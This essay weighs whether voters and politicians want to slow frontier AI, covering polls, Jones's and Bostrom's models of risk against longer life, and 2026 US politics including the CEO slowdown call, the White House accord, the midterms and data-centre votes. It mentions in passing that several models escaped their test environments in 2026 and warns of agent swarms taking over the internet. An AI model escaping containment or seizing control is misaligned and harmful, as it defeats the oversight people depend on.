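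Poll results also depend on which answers respondents are allowed to give. In Quinnipiac's poll, registered voters trusted Democrats over Republicans on AI by 42% to 29%, with 13% volunteering that there was no difference. In NORC's poll from about the same week, Democrats led by only 23% to 21%, because 39% said that neither party could do a good job. NORC surveyed all adults, not just registered voters, but that probably doesn't explain why so many more people in its poll rejected both parties.

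Sponsors seem to affect which questions people hear more than how they answer. The conservative project and the AI Policy Institute wanted to make nearly opposite points in 2024, yet 66% of the conservative project's respondents wanted limits before the questions turned to China. That is close to the 64% who told NORC in 2026 that AI was moving too fast, although NORC had no obvious stake in the answer and used a better sample. Gallup's sponsor wants American leadership in AI but still published the finding that 80% favoured keeping the rules. Sponsors have more influence over the headline. The conservative project emphasised the 14-point move towards speed rather than the half of voters who still wanted limits after hearing about China.

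None of the trade-off questions above gives the size of the loss, which is a bigger problem because rewording them wouldn't fix it. "More slowly" could mean a month or ten years, and falling behind China could mean a slightly worse chatbot or a lost war. The questions also leave out the losses that voters would notice soonest, so people who tell Axios' pollster that breakthroughs can wait haven't agreed to smaller retirement funds or the loss of pipefitting jobs.

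Support for caution held up when poll questions said it would slow development or delay breakthroughs. When the questions mentioned China, a majority still wanted stricter rules, but respondents were divided over slowing down. These results count against the strong version of the claim that voters would press on, which says that mentioning any drawback ends the majority for caution, but not against weaker versions. On this evidence, safety rules would probably survive a campaign about China, but an openly declared slowdown might not.

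In a campaign, unlike in the 2024 survey, voters also hear from both sides. The University of Maryland's surveys presented both, and the arguments for testing AI convinced more people than the arguments against it. The 16-point fall in support for limits after questions about China is therefore probably larger than the same argument would cause in a real campaign. But a campaign could also tell voters how a slowdown would affect their pensions, which none of these pollsters tried.

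## How much delay a self-interested voter should want

Those polls also left out years of life, the loss that should matter most to a selfish voter. If advanced AI could cure the diseases of old age, some people who might have lived for centuries would die during a slowdown. But if AI might kill everyone, a slowdown that made it safer could save the same people. The Stanford economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each tried to work out how much risk is worth taking.

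### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones asks how long people should run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a fixed chance of human extinction each year it runs. Everyone in the model gains equally and would die together, so what is best for society is also best for the average person.

The delay a self-interested voter should want depends on what a year of life is worth. Jones puts it at $250,000 for an American today, about six times the $40,000 that the average person consumes in a year. If running the AI for another year carries a 1% risk of extinction, that risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The AI adds 10% to consumption, so running it is worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, which is more than the gain, so people should switch the AI off immediately.

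As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. If running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, they should stop it once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same satisfaction. People then keep the AI running for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the last. People then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

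In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, both for 10% growth and for a "singularity" that makes income infinite overnight.

| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
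| Quickly (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Very quickly (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones dislikes the results that come from assuming the value of extra income falls slowly, and economists often assume that γ is above 1, which puts a ceiling on satisfaction. With γ at 2, the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to that ceiling, so even infinite income could add only the remaining seventh.

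That ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If people also discount the future by 1% a year, the years ahead of them are worth as much as 50 undiscounted years at the old death rate and about 67 at the new one. A 25% chance of losing all those years would cancel the gain. Most of the tolerance for risk in the lower rows therefore comes from longer lives, with very little from money.

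The median machine-learning researcher in the survey that Grace cited put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. With γ at 2, a selfish voter who believed that figure should refuse the risk for 10% growth, which is far more than AI has added to the economy so far, but accept it for a doubled lifespan.

Income matters too. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the national average values a year of life at only two and a half times their own consumption and should let the AI run even at a 2% yearly risk, while someone who consumes twice the average should refuse even a 1% risk. Selfish poorer voters should want more speed than richer ones, as long as the growth reaches them, which the critics of corporate power doubt.

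In Jones's model, AI never gets safer, so nobody has a reason to wait. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), an extension of the model for effective altruists, adds the option of pausing to reduce the risk. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that some pause was worthwhile in certain cases.

### Bostrom's case for launching fairly soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) mainly asks when to launch superintelligence, and counts only the interests of people now alive. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette and compares the launch instead to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation will die anyway, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

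Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives a higher life expectancy than never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to those 40, the limit would be about 33%.

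But voters can usually wait instead of giving up superintelligence for good. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research continues. If it falls by a tenth every year, the best wait under his formula is about nine years when the risk starts at 50%, eight months at 20%, and no time at all at 10%. Faster safety progress often shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress can make waiting pointless. Binder (2021) had already concluded in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors should accept more risk than would be best for humanity.

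These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom's model gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The model uses that rate because it produces an average of 40 years left to live, but people with that life expectancy rarely die in the next few years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.76% of humanity a year, less than a third of the assumed rate. Using 0.76% in the formula raises the recommended wait at a starting risk of 10% from zero to nearly five years.

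Bostrom considers several refinements and finds that most change the waits modestly. People who care less about distant years should wait longer, while those who expect much better lives afterwards should wait less. The timing of safety research matters more. Bostrom expects this research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he recommends building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. On this view, a selfish voter should favor a delay before a developer uses a new model, like the one Amodei proposes but longer, over a limit on training now. That works only if developers can contain the finished system while they study it, and several models escaped their test environments in 2026.

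*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* met strong objections on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides years of healthy life, ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and perhaps want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit thought the paper's surgery comparison left out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but replied that the paper studies one moral view among several and doesn't by itself support any policy.

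Another commenter said that AI could do worse than kill people, for example by letting a powerful few keep everyone else in servitude forever. If a voter thought such a life as bad as a long, healthy one is good, a 5% chance of it would count as much as a 10% chance of extinction. But delay would reduce this risk only if countries used the time to spread power more widely, which safety research alone might not do.

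Others asked why Bostrom had not given more weight to anti-ageing medicine that doesn't need superintelligence. He accepted that progress on such medicine would justify a longer wait. If people knew the treatments would arrive within five years, they could accept a delay of decades to make AI safe.

### The break-even point for one voter

A calculation shows how the best delay varies with age. Let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, and *d* how much a year's delay would cut that chance. Let *m* be the voter's chance of dying of something else during that year, and *G* the number of years the voter can expect to live after a successful launch.

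Launching now gives the voter (1 − *p*)*G* years on average. Waiting gives one more ordinary year and then, if the voter survives it, a launch with the lower risk *p* − *d*. The total is 1 + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*)*G*. Delay pays when this is more than (1 − *p*)*G*. Dividing both sides by *G* and moving the terms without *d* to the right gives:

(1 − *m*)*d* > *m*(1 − *p*) − 1/*G*

The left side is the chance that the delay saves the voter's life. The right side is the chance that the voter dies waiting for a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small term for the value of an extra year of ordinary life. That term becomes negligible if *G* is very large. This is Bostrom's condition in one-year steps, except that each voter has their own chance of dying.

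*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the chance of dying within a year as 0.127% at age 30 and 4.615% at age 80. If *p* is 10%, a 30-year-old should want a year's delay if it cuts the risk by more than 0.127% × 0.9 ÷ 0.99873, or 0.11 percentage points. An 80-year-old should want it only if it cuts the risk by more than 4.615% × 0.9 ÷ 0.95385, or 4.35 points. A year of safety research would therefore have to remove about 1% of the risk to justify the delay for the 30-year-old, and about 44% for the 80-year-old.

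Repeating the calculation year by year, as voters age and the risk falls, gives the total delay each voter should want. The last column assumes the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth every year.

| Age now | Chance of dying within a year | Cut in risk that justifies one year's delay | Total delay wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13% | 0.11 points | 14 years |
| 40 | 0.22% | 0.20 points | 10 years |
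| 50 | 0.39% | 0.35 points | 6 years |
| 60 | 0.88% | 0.80 points | 2 years |
| 70 | 1.81% | 1.66 points | None |
| 80 | 4.62% | 4.35 points | None |

On these assumptions, everyone aged 62 or younger should vote for at least a year's delay, and everyone older should vote against it. Most American adults are under 63, so a wholly self-interested electorate would slow the frontier.

That majority disappears if waiting reduces the risk by less. If each year of delay cut the risk by only a hundredth, from 10% to 9.9% in the first year, hardly anyone over 28 should want even one year of delay. A halt that also stopped safety research might not reduce the risk at all. Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, yet this matters more to a selfish voter's calculation than anything except age.

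The calculation also assumes that *G* stays the same whenever the launch happens, which makes sense only if AI can reverse ageing. A voter who discounts future years should be more patient. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a 30-year-old should want a year's delay even if it made AI no safer, because an ordinary year now would be worth more than what they would lose by taking the gamble a year later. An 80-year-old would still need the delay to cut the risk by about four points.

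People can therefore oppose faster AI development for selfish reasons. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances and fears not surviving to 65. At 58, a year's delay is in a person's own interest if it cuts a 10% risk by about two-thirds of a percentage point.

### Older voters are the most worried

If voters thought this way, concern about moving too fast should fall with age. But concern rose with age when the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters in June 2026 whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks.

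| Age | More concerned | More excited | Neither, or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| 35–49 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 50–64 | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| 65 and over | 73% | 12% | 15% |

Each age group had only about 200 to 400 respondents, but a 32-point gap between the youngest and oldest is too large to be due to chance. The biggest jump comes at 65, roughly the age at which self-interested voters in the calculation stop wanting any delay.

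The question was about feelings, though, and people can worry about AI and still want it soon. Questions about policy come closer to testing whether voters want a delay. Only 50% of voters under 35 preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. The youngest group was also less likely to support a guaranteed off switch (74% against 86%). So older voters are more worried about AI and also want more control over it, but none of these questions covered whether they would accept a delay.

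Differences between men and women are further evidence that respondents weren't weighing their own life expectancy. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives an 80-year-old man a 5.6% chance of dying within a year and a woman of the same age a 4.1% chance, so a self-interested woman should accept a slightly longer delay. In the institute's survey, women were more concerned than men, by 65% to 47%. But if mortality explained that gap, the far larger difference in mortality between young and old should have made the young much more concerned than the old.

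### Doubts about the benefits

Older voters may not believe that AI will give them more years. Someone who is 80 now and expects a cure for ageing in 2050 has little reason to hurry. In the formula, *G* is then no longer very large, and this voter faces the risks of AI without much reward.

Doubt alone doesn't explain the pattern, however. If nobody expected AI to lengthen their life and everybody put the risk at 10%, the young should still be more worried. An 80-year-old American has 9.4 years left on average and would lose about 0.9 of them in expectation from an immediate launch, while a 30-year-old has 50.3 years left and would lose about five. Doubt could explain the survey only if older people were much more doubtful than younger people, or thought the risk was much higher. Either is plausible, but the institute's published results don't include expected benefits by age.

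If doubt is the main reason, older voters should change their minds fastest once they see results. If researchers used AI to find a drug that slowed dementia, older voters would have evidence that they might personally live longer or better, and they have the least time to wait for another. Since older Americans vote at high rates, the majority for caution could lose its most reliable supporters within a few years. They might still support some slowdowns, because existing models could perhaps find more drugs. A campaign for speed would have to persuade them that further treatments depended on a new frontier model.

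### Children and grandchildren

An old person may care more about a grandchild's future than about their own. Suppose that a year's delay would cut a 10% risk by one point, and that a successful launch would mean a very long life for both of them. The delay lowers an 80-year-old's chance of getting that life by 3.2 points, because they may die before the launch. It raises a 30-year-old grandchild's chance by 0.9 points. A grandparent who valued each grandchild's life as much as their own would need four grandchildren of that age to want the delay.

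Young people also care about their older relatives. A 30-year-old who valued one 80-year-old grandparent's life as much as their own should oppose the same delay. Bostrom suspects that these feelings roughly cancel out. If everyone in a family gave equal weight to all its members, they would all want the same launch date regardless of age. For the old to be more cautious than the young, they must care more about younger relatives than younger relatives care about them. That could be true, since many people under 35 have no children yet.

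People may also care about generations not yet born, which makes extinction much worse than their own death. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) works this out in a model of how people value the future. An extra chance of dying has the same effect on purely selfish people whether they would die alone or with everyone else. Extinction counts for more among people who care about descendants, because their children could otherwise outlive them.

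People disagree about how strong this feeling is. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought most people have a real, if not very coherent, concern for the future of humanity. Another replied that birth rates are falling and that people have put cheap fuel ahead of the climate. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. But someone can favor spending little on future people and still be horrified at the idea that there won't be any.

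Voters who are cautious for their descendants' sake shouldn't change their minds much when AI produces its first cures. Their grandchildren can wait for a treatment but couldn't undo a catastrophe. Evidence that developers could control their models would persuade these voters more than any medical result. If most older voters think this way, support for a slower frontier should last even after they see AI's benefits.

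### General unease

The simplest explanation is that most respondents have never compared a year's delay with their chance of dying. They report how they feel about AI instead, and older people may like it less because it is unfamiliar, disrupts things they know how to do, or reminds them of phone scams. RAND's finding that people more familiar with AI more strongly want America to lead in it is consistent with this explanation.

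If the answers reflected only unease, age should matter less when a question describes a definite measure. Voters under 35 were 15 points below the average in general concern about AI. They were only seven points below it on whether Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI (77% against 84%), but 15 points below it on required review. This evidence is mixed, and unease could easily influence answers to policy questions too.

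Even so, unease probably accounts for much of the age gap, since voters can feel it without having views about longevity or the chance of extinction. It is also the reason most likely to weaken as people use AI. The Belgian panel's worries eased after three weekends of learning about AI, and an older person who finds a chatbot helpful with medical letters may relax too, well before AI cures any disease. Concern should then fall gradually among new users of every age, though one serious accident could bring it back.

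## Whether cautious majorities got their way in the United States in 2026

Americans' worries about AI can slow the frontier only if somebody in power acts on them. The events of 2026 partly tested whether anyone would. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, the heads of several leading developers asked for a slowdown in September, and a national election followed in November. By early December, dozens of towns had voted to restrict data centres, but no law or federal order limited how fast a developer could train better models.

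### How often majorities get the policy they want

For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy, then checked whether the government made the change within four years. Changes favoured by a narrow majority happened about 30% of the time, and those favoured by 80% happened about 43% of the time. Even a very large majority lost more often than it won, partly because the American system makes any change difficult.

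Gilens and Page also compared the influence of middle-income people, the affluent and organised interest groups on policy. Once they accounted for the other two groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect of their own. Many journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy.

Critics think the method can't support that conclusion. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so few cases show whom the government listens to. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the two groups agreed on about nine-tenths of the same questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page's model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) adds that people in the middle can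 be well represented even if politicians listen only to the rich, as long as the two groups agree. But the groups could come to disagree about AI, since the affluent own most of the shares that a slowdown would hurt, and the middle could then lose that representation.

Politicians also respond more to salient issues, meaning those that weigh heavily in people's votes. They can safely ignore a majority that cares more about something else on election day. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips 2012) compared opinion on 39 policies with each state's laws. State policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, but more often on salient issues.

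If AI followed the national pattern, a specific limit with 64% support would have perhaps a one-in-three chance of becoming policy within four years. A few months without a federal law are therefore weak evidence that the public has no influence. Action will probably come first on electricity costs, because voters pay those bills every month and few of them ever see a training run.

### The call for a slowdown

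In July 2026, before their bosses had asked for government help, 1,134 employees of AI developers signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. In September, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

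On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Amodei wanted developers to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's internal work, but said one company acting alone would not be enough. He wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. He also asked the US government for an antitrust waiver, because an agreement among rivals to delay products could look like a cartel under competition law.

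Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, dismissed the risks as overblown.

President Trump refused, telling reporters in Ireland on September 13 that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep that lead. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. He said guardrails were possible but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen. The next day he called the concern a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

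Others in Trump's circle questioned the companies' motives. Vice President JD Vance said frontier companies begging for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). David Sacks, who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, suspected the companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. He added that a developer frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anybody's permission, and that it had a selfish reason to, because it could face huge liability claims after a serious cyberattack.

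The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones can. But a limit on the largest training runs would mostly bind the companies that were asking for it. Telling each company to slow down by itself also ignores the problem in Grace's game, where a developer that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. Altman still partly accepted Sacks's point, saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work on safety. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he described OpenAI as already collaborating with Anthropic and Google.

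### Congress and the September accord

Congressional leaders had not agreed on a plan. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted decisive action to slow development, but Speaker Mike Johnson opposed any moratorium and said the companies could police themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was unsure whether his own bill would get any traction, and that his deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution that would reach a vote. Several senators said that their party's policy lunch that week hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth.

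Democrats had a tactical reason to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber from January, as NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) notes. They could write a stronger bill then and campaign against Republican inaction in the meantime. By September 29 the Senate's bipartisan safety talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that both Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar ruled out committee action before the election. The only AI measure that Congress could plausibly have passed by then concerned electricity costs and would have done nothing about training, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) calls it relatively toothless.

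The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed and called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

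Amodei therefore got something close to the outside scrutiny he wanted, but it has no legal force, and there was no coordinated slowdown. The accord gives nobody the power to stop a training run, though it could still matter if outside evaluators find something alarming and publish it.

### An elected president on the side of speed

American voters already have democratic control over AI in the broad sense, through the officials they elect. In September the president chose faster development, against the wishes of the majority in polls and of several companies he would have had to regulate. This counts against the third step in the argument for a slower frontier, that democratic control would make decisions about AI reflect the public's wish for caution.

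This doesn't mean that voters preferred speed. Voters in 2024 had to accept or reject Trump's positions on AI, immigration, prices and everything else together. He also can't run for president again, so voters angry about AI could punish only his party. And a president who mainly listens to his own supporters hears views that differ from the country's as a whole. Trump's voters were almost evenly divided over a pause and especially keen to stay ahead of other countries.

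Trump's reasons for refusing a slowdown also matter for telling the three views apart. If he expected voters to blame him for lost growth or a lost lead in AI, his refusal is evidence that politicians anticipate a backlash against delay, even before anyone has felt its effects. But Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, so he might have refused a slowdown even if voters would have rewarded it.

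The administration had been able to block Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks in June, so lack of power explains little of the refusal. Garekar reports that officials feared people could get around the models' cybersecurity guardrails, and that they relied on export-control law because the country had no AI-specific safety law. The block didn't need a vote in Congress. In September Trump cited the government's "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies as a reason not to pass new rules.

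Export controls are a poor tool for setting the overall pace of AI development, though. A developer whose customers and staff were all American could carry on, and the controls don't limit the size of a training run unless officials interpret the law very broadly. The president also imposed the June order at his own discretion and could lift it just as easily.

The two decisions suggest that this administration will stop a particular product over a particular security threat but won't slow the industry over a general danger. People who want a slowdown might therefore get further with evidence that a specific model can break into banks than with another poll. But such evidence would probably interrupt releases only briefly, as in June.

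### What AI money bought in the midterms

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress on November 3 and that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races. AI companies and investors tried to influence the result through super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that these groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, up from almost nothing a few years earlier.

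The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Each network has separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans.

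Their most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters hadn't chosen faster frontier development. Leading the Future may still have warned other legislators that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars in attack ads.

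Sataua's tally of the closest contests in November includes these results:

| Contest | Candidate and network | Spending in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R), Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group | $4.8m | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R), Public First | $0.3m | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida 25th, House | Jared Moskowitz (D), Leading the Future | $0.3m | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
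| Florida 25th, House | Scott Singer (R), Public First | $0.9m | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Montana 1st, House | Aaron Flint (R), Leading the Future | $0.6m | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |

Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. In Florida, a Democrat with support from the light-regulation side beat Singer, a Republican with more than three times as much support from the safety side. Party explains these results better than AI policy does. If voters had been choosing mainly on how fast frontier AI should advance, Singer should have done better.

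Leading the Future may also have bought more influence in Congress than its record in close races suggests. Stan reports that the group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left of a fund that started at around $100 million. Money can't change who wins a safe seat, but it can earn the goodwill of someone who will vote on AI bills for years. Even so, Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

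Opponents also outspent the networks on data centres, the issue voters were hearing most about. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, nearly twice what all the AI super PACs on both sides spent combined.

### Did AI boosters lose because they were boosters?

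Newsweek concludes that the politicians who most favoured accelerating AI were the most likely to lose. Its scorecard rates each member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats it had recorded by the day after the election, 13 (87%) were boosters.

That figure means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans, which the article doesn't give. If 87% of them were boosters, then boosters lost no more often than anyone else. Suppose instead that the 15 losers were a random draw from the party:

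| Boosters among all House Republicans | Chance that at least 13 of 15 losers are boosters |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% |

Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centres, the topic that most divides the parties. If the booster label depends on that score, and boosters average 4 while other Republicans average 2.5, about 76% of the party are boosters. A random draw would then include at least 13 boosters about one time in four. But the average is also consistent with a much lower share of boosters, in which case Newsweek's finding would reflect a real pattern rather than chance.

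The Senate figures are weaker. Newsweek says that two of the five defeated Republican senators had booster scores, but gives this as 60% instead of 40%. One of the two, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open Senate seat. Graham, who also lost, received more money from AI booster groups than any other candidate but apparently had no booster score. By the scorecard's measure, most of the Republicans who lost Senate races weren't boosters.

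The national swing to the Democrats is a simpler explanation. Democrats average only 1.97 on data centres, so almost any election in which Republicans lose many seats will unseat many boosters. Republicans could have lost those seats over prices or corruption even if no voter was thinking about AI. A fair test would compare Republican boosters and skeptics in districts that were equally competitive before the campaign. Swing-seat Republicans may be less enthusiastic about data centres than their colleagues in safe seats, which would make 13 out of 15 more impressive, but Newsweek's averages can't show whether they are.

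South Carolina is the best single piece of evidence that AI affected a race. Trump won the state by about 18 points in 2024, and Graham lost it by more than four. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, thinks the industry supported Graham so heavily because it was desperate to keep allies, not because it had reason to consider her an outstanding champion. The money may have hurt her by making the nickname believable. But the advertisements that used the nickname also accused Graham of being the president's puppet and of neglecting the cost of living, so it is unclear which charge moved voters.

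Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption". Data-centre builders got tax breaks while voters paid more for electricity. AI became a prominent issue in 2026 mainly through this complaint, and a candidate could campaign on it without promising to slow frontier AI development.

A Republican who believes that colleagues lost because they were friendly to AI has a reason to vote for the next safety bill, whether or not the belief is correct. Newsweek's weak statistic could therefore influence policy more than a careful study published two years later.

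### What the votes on data centres can slow

Where people could vote directly on data centres, opponents won 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. The votes took place in thirteen states (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). All ten Ohio cities and villages that voted on charter changes backed by a group opposing large data centres passed them, several with more than 70% of the vote. These places aren't typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents are already well organised. But about 70% of Americans also oppose a data centre in their own area.

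State elections could have larger effects. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that new Democratic governors in Georgia, Ohio and Texas have promised moratoria on new data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) calls all three states data-centre hot spots. Maine's incoming governor has also called for a pause. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996. The commission can make data centres pay more of the cost of new power lines and power stations, and that requirement may outlast any moratorium.

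Local opposition was already stopping projects before these votes. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $18 billion of US projects that opponents blocked and $46 billion that they delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The news outlet Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024. Together, the cancelled projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, as much as four or five of the largest AI sites.

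Those totals overstate how much computing the country lost, because developers can often build somewhere else or change their plans. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and pursued the project under county rules. Statewide moratoria are harder to avoid, but a company can still build in another state.

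If bans and moratoria stopped a quarter of all new AI computing, any given amount of computing would arrive about four months late, assuming that none of the blocked computing moved elsewhere and that chip sales kept growing about 2.5-fold a year from the lower level. As with other local vetoes, the delay would grow only if bans kept spreading. Blocking a quarter of construction would require far more than 40 local votes.

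The delay would also come late, because large sites take a long time to build. A pause that began when new governors took office in January 2027 and exempted existing sites would mostly affect computing capacity due in 2029. Several of the promised pauses would last only until a state passed its own rules. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had asked for a pause until the legislature could meet, and its next regular session begins in January 2027. A pause of a few months might lead to stricter electricity rules without measurably affecting frontier models.

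### State laws on frontier models

Three states have gone beyond regulating buildings and passed laws on frontier models themselves. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' main requirements.

| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | None |
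| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, have an independent audit every year | None |

None of the three makes a developer get permission before it trains a model, and none caps computing. They could slow development indirectly. If a company promises in its published framework to stop work when a model reaches a certain level of danger, an auditor can check whether it kept the promise. But companies write their own frameworks, so they can leave such a promise out. The fines are also small. A first violation in New York costs up to $1 million, which OpenAI was earning about every 20 minutes in February 2026.

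Governors vetoed or weakened stronger bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature also passed a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign did not include it. Even these stronger provisions mainly concerned release and would not have capped training.

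Two governors under heavy lobbying cut back the bills' limits before they became law, but the transparency duties survived. This resembles the outcome predicted by people who expect voters to change the rules of AI development more than its speed. But voters never had a say on the cuts, and a referendum on the original bills might have passed, so the record is better evidence about how state governments treat frontier AI than about what voters would have chosen.

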